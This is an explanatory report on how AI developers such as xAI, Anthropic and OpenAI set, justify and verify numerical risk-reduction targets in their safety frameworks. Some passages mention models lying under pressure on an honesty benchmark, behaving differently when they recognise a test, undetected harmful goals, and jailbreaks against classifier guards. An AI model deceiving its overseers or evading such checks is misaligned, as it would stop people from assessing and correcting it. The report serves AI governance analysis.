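# How AI Developers Set and Check Numerical Targets for Reducing Risk

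## What a numerical risk-reduction target is

A numerical risk-reduction target is an AI developer's commitment to reduce a risk from its models, or a measurable proxy for that risk, by a stated amount or to a stated level. For example, a developer might pledge that its chatbot will answer no more than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a nerve agent. A pledge to apply "robust safeguards" doesn't qualify because it includes no number.

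Developers state these targets, where they have any, in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. The main risks are that a model could help people with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, or could automate AI research. Anthropic's framework, published in September 2023, was among the earliest. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped to invent the format. A framework governs whether the company may release a model, whether it may continue developing one, and how closely it must guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy.

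Governments have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and very large training runs to publish a framework and comply with it (statute text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code for meeting the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to describe and justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable.

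Neither text requires a company to express acceptable risk as a probability, and companies seldom do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts them with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical limits are normal. Five large developers have published or updated frameworks since, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found quantitative thresholds missing from some. Developers usually set capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, that triggers stronger safeguards. Capabilities are an indirect guide to risk, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, prefers them in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) because developers can measure them more easily.

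### Risk, and four kinds of number

In safety engineering, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from an international safety standard. Business standards often define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains as well as losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) does not use this broader definition for AI because the aim is to protect people from harm.

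A target has to account for both the probability and the severity of harm. A 1 in 10 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of one that kills 10,000 both amount to ten expected deaths a year, yet a government may be much less willing to accept the rarer, larger event. A developer can address this by describing the severity in words and setting a number only for the probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for the short term, until analysts can quantify severity as well.

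Discussions of AI safety use the word "target" for four kinds of number, which commit a developer to very different things.

A limit on the risk itself caps the probability of a harm of a given severity. A hypothetical limit would allow a model to add at most a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. American aviation rules set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set this kind of limit.

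A required reduction specifies how much a risk must fall, but not the level it must reach. For example, a developer might require safeguards to remove 95 percent of the risk that a model adds. The developer can't tell how much risk the remaining 5 percent represents without knowing the starting risk.

A limit on a proxy measure applies to something a laboratory can count. For example, a developer might require its safeguards to block all but 1 in 200 of a fixed set of test requests about growing a pathogen. Campos and colleagues distinguish indicators of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, from indicators of control, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. They link both to the tolerated level of risk, so that any two of the three determine the third. The tolerated risk and the model's ability, for instance, determine the minimum strength of the safeguards.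 Deriving that minimum requires an account of how ability and safeguards affect harm. Without one, the 1 in 200 limit describes performance on the test set but can't be tied to a level of risk.

A goal to build a safeguard by a certain date is a target for work completed, not for how much the risk falls. A company might promise that by June 30 a second filter will screen every conversation about virology, and it could keep that promise with a filter that hardly works. The European code also calls for dates, but these are a company's forecasts of when one of its models will reach a higher tier of risk, and they don't commit anyone to building anything.

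### Baseline, residual risk and marginal risk

A percentage reduction in risk has no meaning without a baseline, the level of risk it is measured from. Suppose one developer has the only capable model. The yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.0 percent without AI, 3.0 percent if the model is on the market without safeguards, and 1.5 percent if it is on the market with them.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Added by the model |
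|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 percent | none |
| Unguarded model | 3.0 percent | 2.0 points |
| Model with safeguards | 1.5 percent | 0.5 points |

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Here it is 1.5 percent in total, of which the model accounts for 0.5 percentage points. The safeguards cut total risk by 50 percent, from 3.0 percent to 1.5, and cut the risk added by the model by 75 percent, from 2.0 points to 0.5. A company could advertise the 75 percent figure and a critic could cite the 50 percent figure without disagreeing about any fact. The critic could add that total risk with the guarded model is still 1.5 times what it was without AI. Safeguards on the model cannot reduce the 1.0 percent risk that exists anyway, so a target of cutting total risk by 80 percent, to 0.6 percent, would be impossible to meet.

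Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to what other models and tools already cause. If there is only one model, its marginal risk is the added risk in the table. If rival models have already raised the yearly risk to 2.8 percent and the new model without safeguards would raise it to 3.0 percent, its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Ten such releases, each measured against the risk after the previous one, would add 2 percentage points in total, even though each would stay within a limit of 0.25 points.

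The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges this problem in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* and calls it "risk creep". It considers freezing the baseline at a date such as 2023 instead. This would prevent risk creep, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three other baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. They grant that a difference in risk is easier to measure than an absolute level, since catastrophes are too rare to count, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because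 another airline had killed more passengers. Yet at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models in this way. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI, so readers often cannot tell which comparison a company has made.

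### Calculation and judgement

Programme evaluation is one of two older disciplines that deal with figures like those in the table. It estimates what an intervention changed, compared with what would have happened anyway. For example, an evaluator of a job-training course credits it only with the amount by which its graduates' wages rose more than those of similar people who never enrolled. Uplift studies apply the same logic to AI by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that weapons and cyber studies typically compare a model's help with what an internet search would turn up.

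Risk analysis models how harm arises and how often. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, split the work into building scenarios, which trace causes from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. The arithmetic can be simple. For one path, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute expected yearly harm as

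E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They do this once with AI and once without, subtract, and add up the differences over all paths. Analysts usually start with the world without AI because it has a history: *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes its first estimates from historical frequencies and incident reports, then has experts in the field review them.

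Risk targets need both disciplines because nobody can directly measure how many attacks an unguarded model would cause. A company can test a filter on thousands of requests, or give half of a group of volunteers access to a model. It cannot compare the number of attacks in the same world with and without the unguarded model. The 3.0 percent in the table is therefore an estimate of something that developers hope will never happen.

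Such an estimate may rest on calculation, which another analyst could repeat with the same inputs and method to get the same number, or on judgement about what is likely, feasible or acceptable. Most published figures mix the two. Anterola and colleagues show every step of their arithmetic for cyberattacks, but state that they chose all the parameter values themselves, for illustration. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the industry's quantitative estimates often come from consulting experts, whereas those in nuclear engineering come from records of failed components.

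Any method requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues argue that this involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to make this judgement. They also warn that an explicit limit gives companies a reason to underestimate their risk. Because risk estimates were so unreliable in 2024, they advised companies to use a risk limit to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on those thresholds. This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't directly test whether risk is below the limit.

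### The steps, and a test for each number

An invented case will serve from here on. An unguarded model would add a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and the tolerated addition is 1 in 10,000. To set a target and show that it has met it, the developer has to:

1. choose the quantity, here the added yearly probability of such an attack, and name the baseline;
2. set the level, 1 in 10,000, and give grounds for it;
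3. estimate the risk without safeguards, the 1 in 100;
4. measure how much of that risk the safeguards remove, which must be 99 percent;
5. decide how much testing is enough to support that figure;
6. submit the result to outsiders who can check it.

The order follows ordinary risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria before it analyses the risk. The European code adds that if the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer strengthens its safeguards and assesses the risk again from the start.

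At each step, a reader can ask whether someone outside the company could retrace how the developer reached the number, and whether any result could show that the developer missed it. Existing frameworks do poorly on both. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, and add that reliance on internal tests makes it hard for third parties to verify that a threshold has been crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies, found commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons work identifies the right concern but would need to be quantified to be enforced consistently.

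Replacing the phrase with a number does not by itself answer the second question. If the model in the invented case added a 1 in 100 chance of an attack every year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years passing without an attack it caused. At the tolerated 1 in 10,000, that chance would be 99.9 percent. Ten years without an attack would barely distinguish a model that meets the target from one that exceeds it a hundredfold, so evidence of a miss has to come from earlier in the causal chain, from tests of filters or trials with volunteers. A proxy limit is easier to check. An afternoon of testing can refute the claim that a filter stops all but 1 in 200 requests, but working out how many attacks that figure implies takes many steps and estimates.

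A result can show that a company missed its target only if the company has not changed the target. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Revision is sensible when knowledge changes this fast, but it also lets a company move a limit that it is about to cross. California's law requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Under the European code, companies choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they must set the level in advance so that they cannot adjust it when deciding on a release.

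## The numbers in developers' frameworks and the reasons given for them

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all publish safety frameworks, but few of the numbers in them limit a risk. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, came closest by making a model's release depend on two test scores, first in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) and again in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025). Most of the numbers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since July 8, 2026, describe how fast AI must improve, or how well equipped an attacker must be, before Anthropic considers a threshold crossed.

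| Framework | Figure | What it measures | Reason given for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025, and xAI, December 2025 | fewer than 1 in 20 | Restricted biology and chemistry questions that a model answers | None |
| xAI, August 2025, and xAI, December 2025 | fewer than 1 in 2 | Dishonest responses on MASK, an honesty test | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Size of a catastrophic attack | None |
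| xAI, December 2025 | over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Size of a catastrophe | California's legal definition |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | twice the earlier rate | Pace of improvement in AI capabilities | To catch AI progress that speeds itself up; none for the factor of two |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold | Example of a doubled rate | 9 × 9 = 81 |
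| Anthropic, version 3.4 | at least three model generations | Period for establishing the fastest earlier rate | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | within a factor of 5 | Cost of replacing research staff with AI | Explains "competitive"; none for the factor of five |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | millions of dollars | Budget of a well-resourced weapons team | Realistic for actual attackers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | hundreds | Specialists able to develop novel weapons | None |

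Anthropic also sets numbers that apply to its own work and don't measure the size of any risk. These include a risk report every three to six months and unredacted copies for at least 200 employees. It also sets deadlines for goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished one in October 2026 that was due in January 2027.

### xAI's two limits

xAI built its biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test mixes harmless questions with restricted ones, and a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI explained which topics it restricts. They are steps that hold an attacker back, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies or growing a pathogen in cell cultures, and it identified them with outside experts. It did not explain the figure. Nor did it state how many questions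 the test contains, or whether the testers tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

Suppose that a model without safeguards would answer every restricted question. A model that just meets the limit answers 5 percent of them, so its safeguards have cut answers by a factor of 20. In the invented case, the model without safeguards adds a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack. Cutting that risk by the same factor would leave a 1 in 2,000 chance, which is five times the tolerated 1 in 10,000.

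The real cut could be smaller, because an attacker can ask again. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in twenty tries would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Rewordings of a question aren't really independent. A model might refuse every version of most questions and answer every version of a few, so an average of 1 in 20 answered could hide a topic with no protection at all.

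The other limit concerned loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The MASK benchmark compares how a model answers when asked neutrally with how it answers under pressure to lie, and xAI accepted a model that was dishonest less than half the time. xAI reasoned, plausibly, that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. But lying under pressure in a benchmark is very different from escaping human control, and xAI did not describe how one would lead to the other. Nothing in the framework indicates how much more dangerous a model scoring 51 percent would be than one scoring 49. xAI called loss-of-control scenarios speculative and warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The limit could still have caught an unusually dishonest model, but a comparison with xAI's previous model would have been more informative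 for that purpose than a fixed limit of one half.

xAI set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training its models to refuse, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional. It judged nuclear and radiological risk acceptable, mainly because governments control the materials.

The December version is dated December 30, 2025, two days before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, and in it xAI stated that it complied with the law. Both limits remained unchanged, as did a promise to add limits on other benchmarks. xAI had changed its definition of a catastrophe to the one in the statute.

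Neither limit appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, 2026, so xAI dropped them in the first half of that year. The new document has no change log and gives no reason. xAI also removed MASK, the other named benchmarks, and the earlier statement that the framework outlines quantitative thresholds. It now reviews "risk tiers", adds "safety margins", and releases a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It gives no figures for the tiers or the margins. The final decision also reflects an "overall judgment" of the evidence.

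Over the same months, xAI began to describe the danger as more serious. In December it described its models as less capable than professional hackers. In June it wrote that frontier models in general could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance and with developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Removing the only two numerical conditions for release looks like a material change, which California's law requires a company to justify, and xAI did not justify it in the framework.

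Under the old limits, an outsider with access to the test could have shown that a model answered 1 in 10 restricted questions and therefore failed, but the June version contains nothing comparable to check. The old limits were weak, however, and a company might have good reasons to abandon them.

### Anthropic's change from a level of risk to an argument

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic began with a stricter kind of promise, which was to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Like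 other developers, it never defined "acceptable" as a probability.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced the promise. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. In its view, if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

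Anthropic recommends that developers present arguments about risk, whereas earlier versions of its framework listed the controls that future models would need. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. Anthropic came to find lists of controls too rigid because it could not predict which tests or safeguards would be appropriate. It also acknowledged that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment of risk. It would prefer outside bodies, ideally regulators, to decide which arguments are adequate.

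The change removed an unconditional promise but no number, because the earlier wording contained none. The standard now depends on what "significantly more likely" means, as it previously depended on what "acceptable" meant. If safeguards in the invented case left an added risk of 1 in 1,000, the developer might call that insignificant, a critic might point out that it was ten times the tolerated level, and neither wording would settle the dispute.

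Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make the strong argument. The second is when every competitor at that level can make the argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. It reserves the right to pause in other cases. It still assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

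Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk", but its August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words. It describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that the company has failed to detect, as "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. A reader who wants an overall probability has to multiply the chance of such misalignment by the chance that the safeguards fail. If those chances are 1 percent and 30 percent, the result is 0.3 percent. If they are 10 percent and 40 percent, which fits the wording equally well, the result is 4 percent, about thirteen times as much.

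Anthropic had already dropped some numbers. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer of further scaling between a tested model and a capability threshold. In 2024 the company admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates. The same review found that a round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. Both reasons are sensible, but the three-day delay was noticed only because the policy set an exact interval.

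### A doubled rate of AI progress

The most precise numbers remaining in Anthropic's policy concern AI that automates AI research. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up its own improvement until every other danger arrived very quickly. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would have otherwise and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. For this second test, Anthropic compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI.

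Because AI progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic's example is a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. In general, if the normal yearly gain is a factor of g, a rate r times as fast gives

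g^r,

and for g = 9 and r = 2 this is 81. Had Anthropic chosen 4 as its normal yearly gain, a doubled rate would give 16. The 81 therefore illustrates what doubling means and is not itself a threshold.

Anthropic has kept the factor of two since February 2026 but has twice revised its meaning. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. That could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and in April version 3.1 specified the former. The difference is large, because twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. In an investigation of Anthropic that METR published in November, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it. Yet according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI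 to speed up its own development*, the company's scores on an index of AI capabilities had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

In July, version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to half its earlier rate but AI tools restored that rate. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the earlier trend might continue, with gains from AI offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". That purpose explains why the company tracks the pace of progress, but not why it chose a factor of two over 1.5 or 3.

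By November 2026, METR had measured progress against the threshold. Its estimate of 1.9 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so progress could have been above or below the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

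Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic may either "observe or expect" a doubling. With the number, the company and its reviewer had a shared question and a relevant measurement, but the answer still depended on a forecast.

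### Capability thresholds and the judgement behind them

OpenAI also bases its safeguards mainly on what a model can do. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's framework, if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The definition includes no success rate or number of systems. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level, and in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it concluded that Astra had.

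Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the company's new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra computing power. That figure measures how much extra computing power OpenAI was prepared to use for a safeguard, not how much risk the safeguard removes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises its safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, testing and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

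Developers have several reasons for preferring capability thresholds to limits on risk. In 2025 xAI said that AI differs from aerospace engineering because people use one model for so many purposes that the company cannot anticipate them all, and because they use it in private, so others seldom see and report misuse. xAI added in 2026 that the probability of a particular loss-of-control scenario is difficult to predict directly. A company can test a capability before release without knowing how many attackers there are. However, Anthropic found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and in 2024 it began to require an argument, based on current evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold.

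These difficulties are real, but a capability threshold doesn't avoid the estimate it is supposed to replace. Suppose tests show that a model gives a group of attackers a 1 in 100 chance of success where they previously had almost none. If one group tries every year, the model adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 100, and the safeguards in the invented case must remove 99 percent of it. If one group tries every hundred years, the added yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000 and the model needs no safeguards, even though the test result is the same. A company that requires safeguards at this level of capability is therefore assuming something about how often people will try, whether or not it has written that assumption down.

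Anthropic's thresholds depend on similar views. For known weapons, it considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it considers a team with millions of dollars that would need one of perhaps a few hundred specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023. These descriptions are clear enough to guide a test, and the 2023 date fixes a baseline. They do not include Anthropic's estimate of how many such people would attempt an attack, or how much added risk it would accept from them. Crossing a capability threshold also does not necessarily mean that a model poses a high risk. In its review, METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that their catastrophic risk was low.

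If a company published its estimate of the number of attackers, other analysts could see which assumption matters most and argue for a different one. The published estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The company could still base its decisions on capability tests, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended.

OpenAI has since moved further towards measuring capability. On November 30, 2026, it proposed that leading developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, describes perplexity as the company's suggested measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and OpenAI regards it as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model. It would be far easier to measure than a risk.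 However, OpenAI accepts that no such score guarantees control over a model. At the first threshold, it wants developers to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough, a standard that someone would still have to define.

### What the European code asks for

The European code allows companies to use capability thresholds but asks them to be more explicit. For each major risk, a company that signs the code defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It may also base them on the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company also explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

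The developer must also leave a safety margin for possible errors in its assessment. Testers may have failed to draw out everything a model can do, users may find ways to make it more capable after release, and safeguards may work less well than expected. In the invented case, if the estimate of the remaining risk could be five times too low, the developer would need an estimate of 1 in 50,000 or less to be confident of meeting the limit of 1 in 10,000. The code does not prescribe the size of the margin. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a similar numerical margin, but the company abandoned it because it could not tell from its tests whether a model met it.

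xAI took much of the vocabulary in its June 2026 framework from the code, and it cites the code in two footnotes. But it does not describe a single tier or give the size of any margin, so a reader cannot tell what result would lead it to withhold a model. Its 2025 limits were measurable, although they came with no explanation. A framework that followed the code closely would have both a measurable line and a reason for its position.

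Of the ten figures in the table, only the 81 comes with a derivation, which depends on a yearly gain of 9 that Anthropic offers as an example. xAI took one definition of a catastrophe from California law. Anthropic explains what a few of the other figures are for, but not why they have those values. xAI gave no reason for its 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, the only two figures that a model had to meet before release.

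## Setting a target by judgement from trends, feasibility and comparison

A company that can't calculate how much risk is tolerable can still choose a target by a method that outsiders can follow. Public health agencies do this routinely, since nobody can calculate a tolerable rate of smoking or obesity. Healthy People, a US government programme, sets national health targets for each decade. It grew out of management by objectives, an approach Peter Drucker described in a 1954 book. The programme publishes its methods, but the US health department says the targets have often reflected political or policy considerations and "are not strictly statistical constructs" (HHS, 2021).

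### Healthy People and the 10 percent default

Gurley (2010), in *Healthy People 2020*, counted the methods used to set targets for 635 of the programme's measures for 2010. For 46 percent, the experts aimed to do "better than the best" by setting a target for everyone somewhat better than the best rate in any racial or ethnic group. For 30 percent, they chose a percentage improvement on the baseline. They projected a past trend for 4 percent and relied on expert opinion for 3 percent. Most of the remaining targets were to eliminate a problem, cover everyone, or match another programme's goal.

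By late 2009 the country had met 19 percent of these targets, although 71 percent of the measures had improved. Gurley's agency, the National Center for Health Statistics, then calculated how many targets the country would have met if every one had been a fixed percentage improvement. With a 10 percent improvement as the target, the country would have met almost half.

That result led the programme to make a 10 percent improvement its default for 2020. It also dropped "better than the best" as unrealistic. Officials still preferred models and trend projections, and *Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities* (Talih and Huang, 2016) describes the 10 percent figure as a fallback for when data, knowledge or expertise were inadequate. In *About Healthy People 2020*, the office that runs the programme (ODPHP) called the figure "challenging yet achievable"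 and expected about half of the targets to reach it.

The default was therefore based on how fast health measures usually improve, not on an estimate of how much improvement people needed. Under this default, many of the targets missed in the previous decade would also have counted as met, with no change in anyone's health.

The programme has no single default for 2030. Experts follow ODPHP's *Healthy People 2030 Target Setting Methods Flowchart*, which starts with any target in an existing law or programme. If there is none, and the current level isn't already good enough, they look for a trend in at least three comparable data points. If they can't find one, they use either a percentage improvement (most commonly 10 or 20 percent, according to ODPHP's *Target-Setting Methods*) or the smallest change that would be statistically significant.

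Statistical tools narrow the options for a target, but people still choose among them. *Target Setting in Healthy People 2030* (Blakey, Huang and Hubbard, 2021) gives several examples. The share of Americans' calories that came from added sugars was already falling, so the experts projected the trend and picked the middle candidate, a fall from 13.5 percent to 11.5 percent. Childhood obesity was rising, and the experts chose the smallest of three statistically significant changes, from 17.8 percent to 15.5 percent. The trend in adult tobacco use was too unreliable to project, so they chose a standard size of improvement that they considered ambitious yet achievable, which set a target of 16.2 percent, down from 20.1 percent.

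### One set of test results, three targets

An invented example shows how much a target can depend on the method used to set it. Every six months, a developer tests its filter with 2,000 jailbreak attempts, 500 on each of four topics. Over the last four tests, the share of attempts that succeed has fallen from 8.0 percent to 7.0, 6.0 and then 5.0. In the latest test, the share was 2.0 percent for nerve agents, 4.0 for toxins, 6.0 for bacteria and 8.0 for viruses. The developer wants to set a target for a year from now.

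| Method | Working | Target | Progress if the rate falls to 4.0 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10 percent improvement | 5.0 × 0.9 | 4.5 percent | 200 percent |
| Trend projection | 5.0 − (2 × 1.0) | 3.0 percent | 50 percent |
| Matching the best topic | lowest of the four rates | 2.0 percent | 33 percent |

The last column uses Healthy People's own measure of progress:

progress = (latest value − baseline) ÷ (target − baseline) × 100.

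With the same filter and the same test results, the developer could report twice the improvement it had aimed for or only a third of it, depending on which of the three targets it had set. The engineers might give any of these targets if asked what they could achieve.

The methods also rely on assumptions that could be wrong. The projection assumes that the filter will keep improving at the same rate and that attackers won't improve. It also assumes a straight-line trend; if the fall were instead the same percentage each time, the target would be about 3.7 percent. Matching the best topic assumes that the developer can screen questions about viruses as reliably as questions about nerve agents, which may be impossible if more of the virus questions come from legitimate researchers.

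The 10 percent improvement is too small for this test to detect reliably. Healthy People calculates the smallest statistically significant change as

1.96 × √2 × SE,

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. For 100 successes in 2,000 attempts the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so the smallest significant change is about 1.4 points. The 10 percent target requires a change of only 0.5. If the true rate stayed at 5.0 percent, the developer would still have about a one in six chance of meeting the target by luck. Blakey and colleagues advise against such targets.

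None of the three methods accounts for how much harm a successful jailbreak might cause. In the hypothetical case from earlier sections, the safeguards must remove 99 percent of the risk. If the model without safeguards answered every attempt, and risk fell in proportion to the jailbreak success rate, the developer would need to cut that rate to 1.0 percent. Even the strictest target in the table would leave twice the tolerated risk.

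### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic sets many of its safety goals by similarly judging what it can achieve. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic intends the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", almost the US health department's phrase. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company promises to grade its progress publicly.

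In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that many of the goals require different departments to work together, and that it hopes a public goal will act as a "forcing function". It also wants other developers to borrow from its goals and publish their own. Anthropic may change a goal, but says it will try not to make one less ambitious simply because it can't carry that goal out. The public version is redacted, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text.

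Most of the goals are deadlines for finishing a piece of work. One current goal, due in July 2027, is to make "a strong majority" of the security improvements on a list. Meeting it could still leave the most dangerous weakness in place.

GovAI objected that Anthropic both sets the goals and judges its own progress, but also found that the Roadmap makes it easier to assess how realistic the company's plans are. The blogger Zvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the Roadmap as a plan of action that Anthropic is asking others to trust, because the company can change the contents at any time.

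### The red-teaming goal

The Roadmap goal with the most detailed published result concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. The method would target classifier guards, the filters that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons.

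The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company had "moderate confidence" of success, because it had a technical approach in mind but considered this a research problem. The company also set a test in advance, which was to write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

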